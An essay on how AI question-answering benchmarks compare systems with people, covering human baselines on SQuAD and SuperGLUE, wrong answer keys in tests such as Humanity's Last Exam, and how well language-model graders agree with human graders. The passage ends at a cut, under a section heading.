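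The lead later looked even larger on exact match. Tedeschi and colleagues found that the best systems scored 8.3 points higher than people on SQuAD 1.1 and 4.1 points higher on SQuAD 2.0, where the human entry had fallen to 30th on the leaderboard.

A lead like this has several possible causes, and more than one can be at work:

| Why a system might score higher than people | Evidence that would support it |
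|---|---|
| It gives more correct answers | Judges who don't know who wrote each answer accept more of the system's |
| It has learned where reference answers usually start and end | The lead shrinks once people have practised with feedback |
| It has more reference answers to match | The lead shrinks when researchers take one reference away from the system |
| The people were careless or rushed | Other people, with more time or better pay, score higher on the same questions |
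| It relies on peculiarities of the dataset | Its score falls on new questions much more than people's scores do |

On SQuAD 1.1, systems led the human figure by 8.3 points on exact match but only about 4.2 on F1. These scores suggest that systems were ahead partly because they chose better start and end points for their answers. Finding an answer that people had missed completely would add equally to both measures, while correcting a boundary would add more to exact match, because people already had partial credit under F1. At least half of the exact-match lead therefore seems to come from questions on which people were partly right. This estimate is rough, because the two leads date from different years and may belong to different systems.

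On SQuAD 2.0 the two leads were much closer together, at 4.1 and 3.5 points, which fits the same explanation. The human answer on that version was chosen by vote, which would have removed some odd answer boundaries, and boundaries don't matter on questions that have no answer.

### Practised people and new questions

The best evidence on SQuAD comes from Miller and colleagues, who practised and then took the test themselves. They compared their own F1 scores with those of more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard, both on SQuAD and on four new test sets that they paid crowdworkers to write. Some of the results were:

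| F1 (%) | SQuAD | New Wikipedia questions | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised people | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |

The human SQuAD score comes from the development set and the systems' scores come from the test set, but nearly all the systems scored about the same on both.

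BERT-Large scored 1.5 points above the crowdworkers' 91.2% and 2.4 points below the practised researchers, so whether it had passed "human performance" depended on which group it was compared with. The same applies to the September 2018 result that passed the crowdworkers' score, since a system needed almost four more points to match the researchers, who knew what a SQuAD answer normally looks like.

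The new Wikipedia questions also tested whether systems had been fitted to the original hidden test. Hundreds of submissions had been scored on it, so developers might have kept whichever changes happened to raise their scores. Crowdworkers wrote 7,938 new questions about 48 other articles, with the original instructions, interface and time limits, and the original pay adjusted for inflation. Systems fitted to the old test should have lost more points than people did on the new one. XLNet and the practised people each lost 2.7 points, and the researchers found no sign of such fitting in the other systems either, so overuse of the test set doesn't explain why systems scored above the crowdworkers.

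Scores fell on text from other sources. On Amazon reviews, XLNet lost 13.4 points, while people lost 3.0. Vaguer questions would not explain this difference, because they would have lowered people's scores as much as the systems'. The researchers also checked whether the new sets differed in answer types, sentence structure or the kinds of reasoning required, but none of these explained much of the drop.

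On *New York Times* articles, XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match, while BERT lost only about 2 points of F1. Because XLNet's exact match fell so much further than its F1, it must often have marked text that overlapped the reference answer but began or ended in a different place. Its method of choosing where answers end, which had helped it on Wikipedia, apparently failed on newspaper text. The researchers ruled out unusual characters and punctuation as the cause.

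The progress on SQuAD was still real. Across the four new sets, each extra point on SQuAD went with another 0.92 to 1.36 points on the new questions. Training on more varied data helped in at least one case. Delphi, which was trained on several question-answering datasets, beat every SQuAD-only system on the Reddit and Amazon questions, though it still scored below people. All these systems date from 2020 or earlier, and the gap may well be smaller for current language models.

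### Unequal tests

Tedeschi and colleagues looked at how researchers had obtained the human scores for SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks. The best systems outscored people on six of them. They found that the comparisons between systems and people were uneven in ways that have different consequences.

On most of the tasks, people answered only a sample of the test questions, often just 100. For BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, those 100 questions were 3% of the test set. People scored 89.0% and the best system listed scored 92.4%, but a human score based on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the difference could be due to chance. The small sample makes the human score less certain but doesn't bias the comparison towards people or systems.

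Low pay and hurried work favour the systems. Hourly pay ranged from $3.60 on one task to $23.75 on others, and was unpublished for some tasks. One of the tasks with unpublished pay was MultiRC, a reading task in which people and systems mark each suggested answer true or false. People scored 81.8% and the best system 89.6%. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that poor pay lowered the human score here too, but they did not test this.

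The researchers also found mistakes in the reference answers. One MultiRC question asks what factors change the motion of a moving object. The reference answers mark "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A BoolQ question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the reference answer is "true". A careful reader loses a point on both questions, but a system can sometimes get the point by picking up accidental patterns that the training and test questions share.

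Overlap between training and test questions can greatly raise a system's score. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a study of WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, in which the model BART had to answer from memory. Its exact match fell from 76% to below 2% on questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. Human participants don't get thousands of practice questions that include the answers to the test. SQuAD systems seem to have depended less on overlap, since they still performed well on new Wikipedia articles.

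Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, and that nobody could claim the opposite either. That seems right for a general claim about understanding language. The evidence clearly supported a narrower claim, such as that a system matches SQuAD's references more often than hurried crowdworkers do.

They also want a system to explain its answers before anyone calls it superhuman. An explanation would help catch a system that is right for the wrong reasons, but it is a separate requirement, because a system could give more correct answers than people without being able to explain them.

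A system with a high average can also fail on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple prompts in groups of four variants. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly at the first attempt, but the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeats and variants.

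Much of that fall comes from requiring every answer to be right. Four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right only 88.5% of the time. People make slips too, so a fair comparison would score their answers by the same all-or-nothing rule. The prompts were also chosen partly because a failure on them would be surprising, so they don't represent everyday questions well.

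### What to report about the people

Most of these problems would be easier to judge if researchers described their human participants as fully as they describe their models. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines, which are human scores used for comparison with AI. It concludes that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of superhuman performance, and offers a checklist for designing, running and reporting baselines.

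A more specialised standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), covers tests of what AI models know about chemistry and biology. It calls for a report to include:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them
- the conditions of the test, including what resources people could use
- statistics on how people performed, with a reason if the summary measure differs from the one for the model
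- any differences between the test that people took and the one the model took

For SQuAD 1.1, this would mean reporting alongside the human score of 91.2% that each prediction came from one crowdworker, that the instructions suggested 24 seconds a question, and that systems had an extra reference to match. Tedeschi and colleagues also recommend that researchers publish every person's answers, so that others can work out what a vote among the participants would have scored, or how the best participant did, without hiring anyone new.

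Developers don't yet report all of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three gave several of the recommended details, but many others appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

Some researchers prefer not to use a human score. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, bases its pass mark on what the work requires. Its developers argue that a human pass rate would depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work first, and that there is no standard choice for any of these. Instead, they estimate how much expertise and time a person would need for each task.

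The argument applies to every human score, including SQuAD's, and is a good reason not to call any one of them "human performance". Still, a score from people whose experience and working conditions are known gives readers information that a pass mark doesn't. STREAM allows either choice, but researchers who leave out a human comparison should explain why it would be inappropriate or impractical and give another point of reference, such as expert judgments or the scores of earlier models.

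### When the answer key is wrong

Even a perfectly run human test doesn't show whether the reference answers are right. The reference answers also limit how high a correct system can score. If one is wrong or leaves out an acceptable answer, a system can answer correctly and still lose the point, however well people agree.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, each with one correct answer, and five of the references are wrong. A system that always answers correctly would score 95%. If a system scores 93%, as many as five of the seven answers marked wrong may be correct.

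The real accuracy behind the 93% depends on how often the system's answer happens to match a wrong reference:

| Wrong references matched | Correct answers to the 95 sound questions | Accuracy on the sound questions | Real accuracy on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 97.9% | 93% to 98% |
| 2 | 91 | 95.8% | 91% to 94% |
| 5 | 88 | 92.6% | 88% |

The last column gives a range because a system that doesn't match a wrong reference may have given the correct answer or some other wrong one.

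If *r* is the score, *e* the share of references that are wrong, and *m* the share of those wrong references that the system matches, then the system's real accuracy lies between *r* − *em* and *r* + *e* − 2*em*. With *r* = 0.93, *e* = 0.05 and *m* = 0, the range is 93% to 98%, as in the first row.

A system is most likely to match wrong references if it learned from the same annotators or the same faulty web page. On this benchmark, a system could score above 95% only by matching some wrong references, and could score 97% only by matching at least two.

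The same caution applies when a system scores slightly higher than people. If a careful person scored 91% and the system 93%, the system might know more, or it might have matched two wrong reference answers that the person didn't.

The error rate is usually an estimate as well. If somebody checked 200 questions and found ten wrong references, the estimate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. The highest score an always-correct system could get would then be between about 91% and 97%, so a score of 93% could be above or below it.

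When OpenAI checked its SimpleQA benchmark, it separated mistakes in the answer key from mistakes by the person checking it. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark, which consists of short factual questions that two people had independently answered the same way. As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the key on 94.4% of them.

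The developers examined the other 5.6%. In half of these cases, the third person had made a mistake or the automatic grader had wrongly rejected a good answer. The other half, 2.8% of the sample, had a real problem, such as an ambiguous question or websites that disagreed. The developers therefore estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%.

The 94.4% figure is therefore too low to use as a ceiling, since a system that was always correct could score around 97%. The check would also miss an error if all three people had relied on the same mistaken source, because they would have agreed and nobody would have looked at the question again.

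Google researchers later produced *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of 1,000 questions drawn from SimpleQA. They removed duplicates, balanced the topics and reconciled conflicting sources, partly to deal with incorrect labels. They also changed the instructions for the automatic grader, so a model's scores on the two versions can differ for reasons other than better reference answers.

### Humanity's Last Exam

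Errors in the answer key are a more serious problem on very difficult benchmarks, where few people can check the answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such test, whose final version has 2,500 expert questions from many academic fields. Each question was supposed to have an unambiguous, verifiable answer, and the developers accepted only questions that leading models had failed to answer.

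That filter makes the test harder, but it also concentrates mistakes. Suppose contributors submit 100 questions and five have wrong answers. If models can answer 60% of the 95 sound questions, the filter removes 57 and leaves 38. The five faulty questions probably all survive, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The error rate rises from 5% to almost 12%. If models could answer 90% of the sound questions, the error rate would be about a third. Expert review should catch some of these errors. Scale AI, the data company that built the test with the Center for AI Safety, also ran a public search for mistakes before the question set became final in April 2025.

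The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which compared answers with the published literature and found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had incorrect or misleading answers. According to the article, the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

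Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, audited all 2,500 questions in HLE. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the accompanying explanation, and language models tried each question eight times to help identify doubtful stored answers. Internal experts made the final decisions. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

Not all of the 1,143 revisions corrected a wrong answer. Some changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a score, and others repaired formatting or an unclear question. But in all five subjects that the researchers revised, the most common fault in an answer was that it was wrong. For example, one item described a method in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The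 answer key gave a rate below 1 because of tiny differences in how chips do the calculations. In theory the rate is exactly 1, and the experts changed the answer.

The corrections typically raised models' scores by seven to ten points across the whole test. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, models gained 30 to 40 points. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 33.4% to 43.3% overall and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the changed questions.

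Part of the gain might come from the correction method, because models helped find suspicious answers and sometimes suggested repairs. This could have moved the new key towards the answers models tend to give. Expert decisions reduce this risk but don't remove it. A stronger test would have experts correct a random sample of questions without seeing any model's answer.

The corrections changed the scores much more than the ranking. The seven models in the researchers' results table stayed in the same order, apart from two that had been tied. Voorhees found something similar at TREC, where using different assessors' judgments hardly affected which system came first. The gaps between models did change, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. A faulty answer key distorts comparisons with a fixed figure, such as a human score or 100%, more than it distorts the ranking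 of models.

Models had also been confident in many of the answers that were wrong under the old key. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error (a measure of the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28. An easy way to look for bad references may therefore be to review the questions on which several good models confidently give the same unexpected answer. The models could all be wrong, so a person would still have to check.

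Errors in the answer key matter more as scores rise. The best model in Phan and colleagues' original paper scored 8%. If 5% of the reference answers were wrong, those errors could account for only about one in twenty of its misses. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The same error rate could account for almost one in five of that model's misses.

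The 74.2% also shows that FutureHouse's 29% can't simply be applied to the whole exam. If 29% of the references were wrong and the model never matched a wrong one, it could not have scored more than 71%. Other subjects may have fewer errors, some of the "misleading" answers may still be the ones a good system would give, or the model may sometimes have matched a wrong reference. The score alone doesn't show which of these is true.

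The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. The top two models each scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge questions.

The scores of 74.2% and 68% belong to different models answering different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the cleaner key. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its models also had no tools and one attempt at each question. Refining a benchmark can raise or lower scores, depending on what else changes. When Artificial Analysis revised the faulty questions in its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, it also removed questions that had become too easy and added new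 ones, and models scored two points lower on average.

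## Automatic graders of short answers compared with human graders

Language models now do much of the grading for question-answering benchmarks. Researchers often justify using a model as a grader by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For short factual answers, good models can meet this standard if they have a reference answer to compare with. But two graders that agree with people equally often can still give the same system scores many points apart.

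### Setting the two figures side by side

The comparison has four steps:

1. At least two people independently grade the same answers.
2. Researchers calculate how well these people agree, usually with a chance-corrected coefficient such as Cohen's kappa or Scott's pi.
3. The automatic grader grades the same answers, and researchers use the same coefficient to calculate how well it agrees with the people.
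4. They compare the grader's figure with the human one.

The third step leaves a choice open. Researchers can compare the grader with one person, average its agreement with each person, or combine the human grades into a majority verdict. Suppose three people and an automatic grader each grade 90% of answers correctly and make independent mistakes. The grader is exactly as good as a person, but its result depends on the comparison:

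| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people with each other | 82% |
| The grader with one person, or with the average person | 82% |
| The grader with the majority of the three people | 87.8% |
| One of the three people with that same majority | 91% |

Suppose three people and an automatic grader each judge 90% of answers correctly as right or wrong, and their errors are independent. Any two of the people then agree on 82% of answers, while the grader agrees with the majority of the three on 87.8%, because the majority is correct 97.2% of the time. Comparing the 87.8% with the 82% would wrongly suggest that the grader is better than the people. Each person agrees with the majority on 91% of answers, which makes the grader look worse, but only because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. A fairer method is to hold out one person and compare both that person and the grader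 with the others. This works best with at least four people, because with only three, the remaining two may disagree.

Comparing the grader with a single person avoids the problem with majority votes, but the result depends on who that person is. If one of the three people were right only 80% of the time, the grader would agree with that person on 74% of answers and with each of the others on 82%. Averaging over all three reduces this dependence.

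### From string matching to language models

Older automatic graders rejected many good answers. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) collected 1,490 different answers that twelve systems gave to 301 Google queries from Natural Questions. Two of the researchers each graded every answer without knowing which system had written it, though they could use a search engine. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), for a kappa of 0.73, and a third person settled those cases. Most disagreements involved questions that were ambiguous, had several possible answers, or had answers that change over time.

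The graders accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half of these meant the same as a reference answer but used different words. Others gave a different level of detail, such as "1960" instead of "July 4, 1960", or named a correct item that was missing from the reference list. Sometimes the reference answer was wrong, such as "K'iche" instead of "Mestizos" for the largest ethnic group in Mexico.

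InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, lost the most from exact-match grading because it tended to write long answers. It scored 12.6% by exact match, but people accepted 71.4% of its answers. With 64 sample questions and answers in its prompt, it scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% by human judgment. It then ranked first of the twelve systems by human judgment but second to last by exact match. Kendall's tau between the exact-match and human rankings was 0.23, compared with about 0.95 between rankings based on different TREC assessors.

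Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, gave a second person and several automatic graders the same test. They treated one person's grades as the standard and measured how often each of the others gave the same grade. These are some of the results for answers to Natural Questions:

| Grader | Answers by FiD | Answers by ChatGPT-4 | Answers by Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
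| Second person | 96.3% | 96.6% | 95.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.6% | 80.9% | 69.5% |
| String matching | 89.7% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

GPT-3.5 did nearly as well as the second person on the short answers of FiD, an older system, but worse than string matching on the long answers of Bing Chat. For the chatbots, string matching only required a reference answer to appear somewhere in the response. People accepted just under 80% of Bing Chat's answers and ranked it among the top two of five systems, while GPT-3.5 accepted 54% and ranked it last. A grader that does well on one system's answers may therefore do badly on another's, even when the questions are the same.

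### Matching answers to a reference

Later models are much better graders. Chandak and colleagues tested them on answers from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. Each system answered a different set of 200 MMLU-Pro questions, for a total of 800 answers. All four answered the same 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, for a total of 792.

One study compared two ways of using a language model as a grader. In answer matching, the model sees the question, the response and a reference answer, and decides whether the response matches the reference. In the other method, the model has no reference and must work out whether the response is correct.

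One MMLU-Pro question shows why a reference answer helps a grader. It asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen double in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The language model Gemma 3 answered 2.89 joules per kelvin, which is the correct change for the gas alone. The surroundings lose the same amount, so the total is 0. A grader could easily make the same mistake and accept the answer if it had no reference, but with one it only needs to compare 2.89 with 0.

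The researchers first tried grading with and without the reference answer on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check by rule. DeepSeek V3 reached a pi of 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference, so it graded better than DeepSeek V3, which is about 400 times its size, did without it.

For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the grades of one of the two human graders served as the standard. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Scout, when given reference answers, agreed with this grader about as well as the other human grader did, and some small Qwen3 models came close. Models without reference answers did clearly worse. When DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded without reference answers, more than 80% of their mistakes were accepting answers that people had rejected.

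Chandak and colleagues add that answer matching has only recently become good enough, as Llama 2, from 2023, did it poorly. Swapping one recent model for another as the grader barely changed the ranking of systems, and the researchers saw no sign that models favoured their own answers. They did not test whether a system could fool the grader, for example by giving several answers so that one might match.

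These results cover only part of each benchmark. Before the human filtering described earlier, DeepSeek V3 had reduced MMLU-Pro from 12,000 questions to about 5,500 by removing those that seemed to need their multiple-choice options. Probably only about three in ten of the original questions would pass both filters.

The study by Kamalloo and colleagues suggests that people would agree less on the excluded questions, because many of the disagreements in that study came from ambiguous questions and questions with several answers. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that their findings don't apply to questions with several correct answers. Their models received the main rules that the human graders followed, so the results show that a model can apply clear rules to clear questions about as consistently as a person can. Whether a model would grade answers to the excluded questions as people would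 is unknown.

### What three annotators can support

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 language models as graders on 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA. Three experienced annotators compared each answer with a reference and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.801 across the three pairs of annotators. The researchers calculated each model's kappa with each annotator and averaged the results, so they were comparing the models with the average annotator.

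Five of the 54 models scored above 0.801. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 0.813, a lead small enough that it could be due to chance.

Han and colleagues use a looser standard, which 27 models meet. They first require a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 models achieve. They then calculate a z-score, which they describe as a Turing test for judges:

z = (the model's kappa − the mean human kappa) / the standard deviation of the human kappas

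Of the 27 models, 23 have a z-score between −1 and 1 and are classed as "human-like". The other four score above 1 and are classed as "super-consistent". The lowest kappa among all 27 is 0.753.

The weak point is the standard deviation, which comes from only three kappas. If the three pairs of annotators have kappas of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, the standard deviation is about 0.008, and a model with a kappa of 0.75 fails with a z-score of about −6. If one annotator is careless, the two pairs that include this person might each have a kappa of 0.76 and the third pair 0.88. The mean is still 0.80, but the standard deviation rises to 0.057, so the same model passes with a z-score of −0.9 only because one annotator was careless.

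Some of the published z-scores also don't follow from the formula. Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa of 0.798, slightly below the human mean, so its z-score should be negative, but the paper gives 0.61. GPT-4.5 counts as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while a model with a lower kappa, 0.804, counts as super-consistent. Han and colleagues write that the human mean varies with the model in the group, but their formula for it uses only the agreement between pairs of people, which doesn't change when a model joins the group. The kappas are therefore safer to rely on than the count of 27.

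The study's almost 2,000 answers are enough to estimate fairly precisely how well the models agreed with these annotators. The study can't show how much other annotators would differ from one another. Grading more answers would not help, because there would still be only three pairs of annotators. Ten annotators would give 45 pairs, although these would not be fully independent, since each person would appear in nine.

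Han and colleagues leave open whether the super-consistent models are more reliable than people or miss subtleties that people notice. Either is possible, because a grader can score above the human figure just by making fewer random mistakes.

### Graders that fall short of people

Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) found a clear gap between people and an automatic grader on *BLUEX v2*, their benchmark of written questions from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities. The grader, a Brazilian language model called Sabiá-4, broke each official answer into yes-or-no criteria and then decided which of them a response met.

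Two people checked Sabiá-4's grading of five systems' responses to 11 questions, which produced 200 verdicts on individual criteria. The two people agreed with each other on 94.5% of the verdicts, for a kappa of 0.82. Sabiá-4's verdicts matched the first person's on 89.5% (a kappa of 0.69) and the second person's on 87% (0.64).

Because every verdict is yes or no, we can also use these percentages to calculate how often the model contradicted both people. It disagreed with the first person on 21 verdicts and with the second on 26, a total of 47 disagreements. The two people disagreed with each other on 11 verdicts, and the model disagreed with exactly one of them each time, which accounts for 11 of the 47. The other 36, most of the total, were on verdicts where the people agreed. Each of those verdicts counts as two disagreements, so the model contradicted both people on 18 verdicts.

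Santos and colleagues call the human kappa of 0.82 the "practical ceiling" for their method. It is a reasonable target but not a limit, because a grader that matched the human graders on all 189 verdicts on which they agreed would average 97.25% agreement with them.

The sample is small, so each kappa could be off by about 0.1. The human graders used criteria that Sabiá-4 had written. If those criteria omitted something important, the humans and the model could agree on every verdict and still give a response the wrong score. Sabiá-4 is also one of the 21 systems the benchmark ranks. Santos and colleagues found no sign that it graded any family of models more leniently, but responses to 11 questions could reveal only a large bias.

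The gap is much wider in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026), a study of two small language models that can run on a local computer. Nine people rated 300 responses from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between any two people's ratings was 0.967. The correlation between the model's ratings and the average human rating was only 0.275 for Llama 3 8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5 7B.

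The human raters agreed so closely that averaging their ratings made almost no difference to the models' correlations with them. Under the usual assumptions, Qwen2.5's correlation with a single rater would have been about 0.335, compared with 0.340 for the average. Noise in the human ratings therefore can't explain the models' poor results.

When Tiwari had the models rate each response three times, Llama 3 gave the same score every time for 97.3% of responses and Qwen2.5 for 92.3%. Llama 3 nevertheless agreed less with people than Qwen2.5 did, so repeated grading can show that a grader is consistent but does not show that its scores are correct.

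Both models had a scoring guide but no reference answers, and Chandak and colleagues found that grading is harder without them. Only 60 of the 300 responses were to factual questions, and the models did better on these, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68. All the responses came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. The results are a reason for caution about small graders without reference answers, but they provide little evidence about the best current models.

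### How equal agreement can hide leniency

All these comparisons use a single number to describe how well a grader agrees with people. That number doesn't show whether the grader more often accepts wrong answers, which raises a system's score, or rejects correct ones, which lowers it.

Correlation is the least informative measure of whether a grader scores higher or lower than people. If a grader gave every response 20 points more than people did, its correlation with them would still be perfect. Tiwari's two models rated responses higher than people did, Llama 3 by an average of 23 points and Qwen2.5 by 9.5, which the correlations alone would not have shown. Han and colleagues added kappa to their test for this reason. They describe a hypothetical grader that scores answers 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1 and has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45.

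Kappa can still fail to reveal a large bias when there are only two grades. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show how. The benchmark consists of questions about long records of what AI agents have done, and the language model Qwen3-32B grades the answers. At least two people also graded 300 of GPT-5.2's answers, and a majority vote settled their disagreements. Qwen3-32B's grade differed from the final human grade on 22 answers, so agreement was 92.7%.

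Of those 22 mistakes, seven were wrong answers that the model accepted and 15 were right answers that it rejected. People had accepted 205 of the 300 answers, or 68.3%, while the model accepted 197, or 65.7%. The first row of this table shows the actual result, and the others show what would have happened if the same number of mistakes had fallen differently:

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Agreement | Kappa | GPT-5.2's score |
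|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15 | 92.7% | 0.83 | 65.7% |
| 11 | 11 | 92.7% | 0.83 | 68.3% |
| 22 | 0 | 92.7% | 0.82 | 75.7% |
| 0 | 22 | 92.7% | 0.84 | 61.0% |

The most lenient grader would give GPT-5.2 almost 15 points more than the strictest, but their kappas differ by only 0.02. Scott's pi would give nearly the same values as kappa. Zhao and colleagues report no agreement figure for the annotators before the majority vote, so there is no human ceiling to compare with the 92.7%. A grader that matched such a ceiling could still have any of these patterns of mistakes.

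The same grader can also overestimate one system's accuracy and underestimate another's. Qwen3-32B accepted 92.7% of GPT-5.2's right answers and 7.4% of its wrong ones. If these rates held for every system, a system that was right 30% of the time would score 33%, and one right 90% of the time would score about 84%. Weak systems score too high because they give more wrong answers for the grader to accept by mistake.

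The lowest-scoring memory system in the benchmark's main comparison got 12.3%. If the grader made errors at the same rates on this system, only about 6% of the system's answers would have been right, and more than half of its score would have come from wrong answers that the grader accepted. This estimate is rough because the 7.4% error rate is based on only seven mistakes, but it shows that a grader with good overall agreement can be unreliable for systems that are usually wrong.

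Most of Sabiá-4's mistakes on BLUEX v2 were also lenient. Santos and colleagues consider leniency preferable to strictness in a benchmark meant for ranking models, but the two have the same effect on the gap between systems when the error rates are equal. If two systems are right 90% and 50% of the time, a grader that accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones would score them 92% and 60%. A grader that rejects every wrong answer and 20% of right ones would score them 72% and 40%. Both graders rank the systems correctly and shrink the gap from 40 points to 32.

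Rankings are in more danger when a grader's error rates differ from system to system. Kamalloo and colleagues found an example when they used InstructGPT to grade the answers in their study, including its own:

| Version of InstructGPT that answered | Accepted by people | Accepted by InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Without sample questions in its prompt | 71.4% | 77.1% |
| With sample questions in its prompt | 75.8% | 67.8% |

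The grader was too lenient with the first version and too strict with the second, and it ranked them in the wrong order. The first version wrote long answers that often included invented details. Kamalloo and colleagues found claims they could not trace to any source in 47 of the 86 answers people had rejected, and InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47. GPT-4, a stronger grader, accepted only nine. An agreement figure that pools all the systems would average these errors, so researchers who want to trust a ranking need to check the grader's two error rates separately for each system, or at least for each style of answer.

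## Agreement on long answers and research reports

People agree less about long answers than about short ones, and how much they agree depends heavily on which answers they compare. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare research reports written by AI systems. Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs when the reports came from six systems, but on 73.1% when they came from one strong system and one weak one.

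People have more to disagree about in long answers. If two writers agree 90% of the time on whether a point belongs in an answer, and their agreement on each point is independent of the others, they will agree on all of ten possible points only 35% of the time. Even then, they will word those points differently.

Graders also have to weigh one quality against another. Suppose report A covers 80% of what a reader needs to know but supports only 70% of its claims with sources, while report B covers 60% and supports all of its claims. Two experts could agree on all four percentages and still prefer different reports.

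### Two people writing the same long answer

For *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022), annotators wrote paragraph-long answers to ambiguous factual questions, such as who ruled France in 1830, which has two answers because a revolution changed the ruler that year. The annotators received notes listing each question's possible meanings, a short answer for each meaning, and relevant Wikipedia passages. Two annotators answered each development and test question.

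The researchers measured agreement between answers with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Like token F1, it combines precision and recall. Pairs of ASQA answers averaged 49.6 out of 100, while pairs from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", averaged 16.9.

Unlike the Reddit users, ASQA's annotators had all taken the same training course, with a video session and an exam. Stelmakh and colleagues warn that the shared notes may also have inflated the annotators' agreement. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) point out in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* that Reddit users could read earlier answers and might have wanted to add something different.

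To see how much the notes mattered, Stelmakh and colleagues had annotators answer 200 questions without them. They scored all the answers with DR, which combines ROUGE-L with a test of content. In that test, a language model uses the long answer to answer a clarified version of the question for each possible meaning. DR is the geometric mean of ROUGE-L and the average token F1 between the model's replies and the stored short answers. The researchers also compared pairs of answers to 45 questions themselves, without knowing who had written them.

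| | People with notes | People without notes | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 49.4 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Content test | 77.4 | 39.0 | 26.4 |
| DR | 61.8 | 42.3 | 33.7 |
| Share of points won in human comparisons | 88.9% | 74.4% | 36.7% |

People with the notes scored almost 20 points higher on DR than people without them, mostly because the notes showed which meanings the benchmark would test. The people without notes had also not trained for this version of the task, which may explain part of the difference. Their score is a fairer comparison for a system that receives only the question. A system given the notes scored 52.5, ten points above the people without them.

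Word overlap shows very little of this. The best system scored less than three points below people without notes on ROUGE-L, but it won only half as many points as they did in the human comparisons. ROUGE-L also understates the gap between people with and without notes, because the researchers scored answers written with notes against one reference answer and answers written without notes against two.

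### When a system overlaps more than people do

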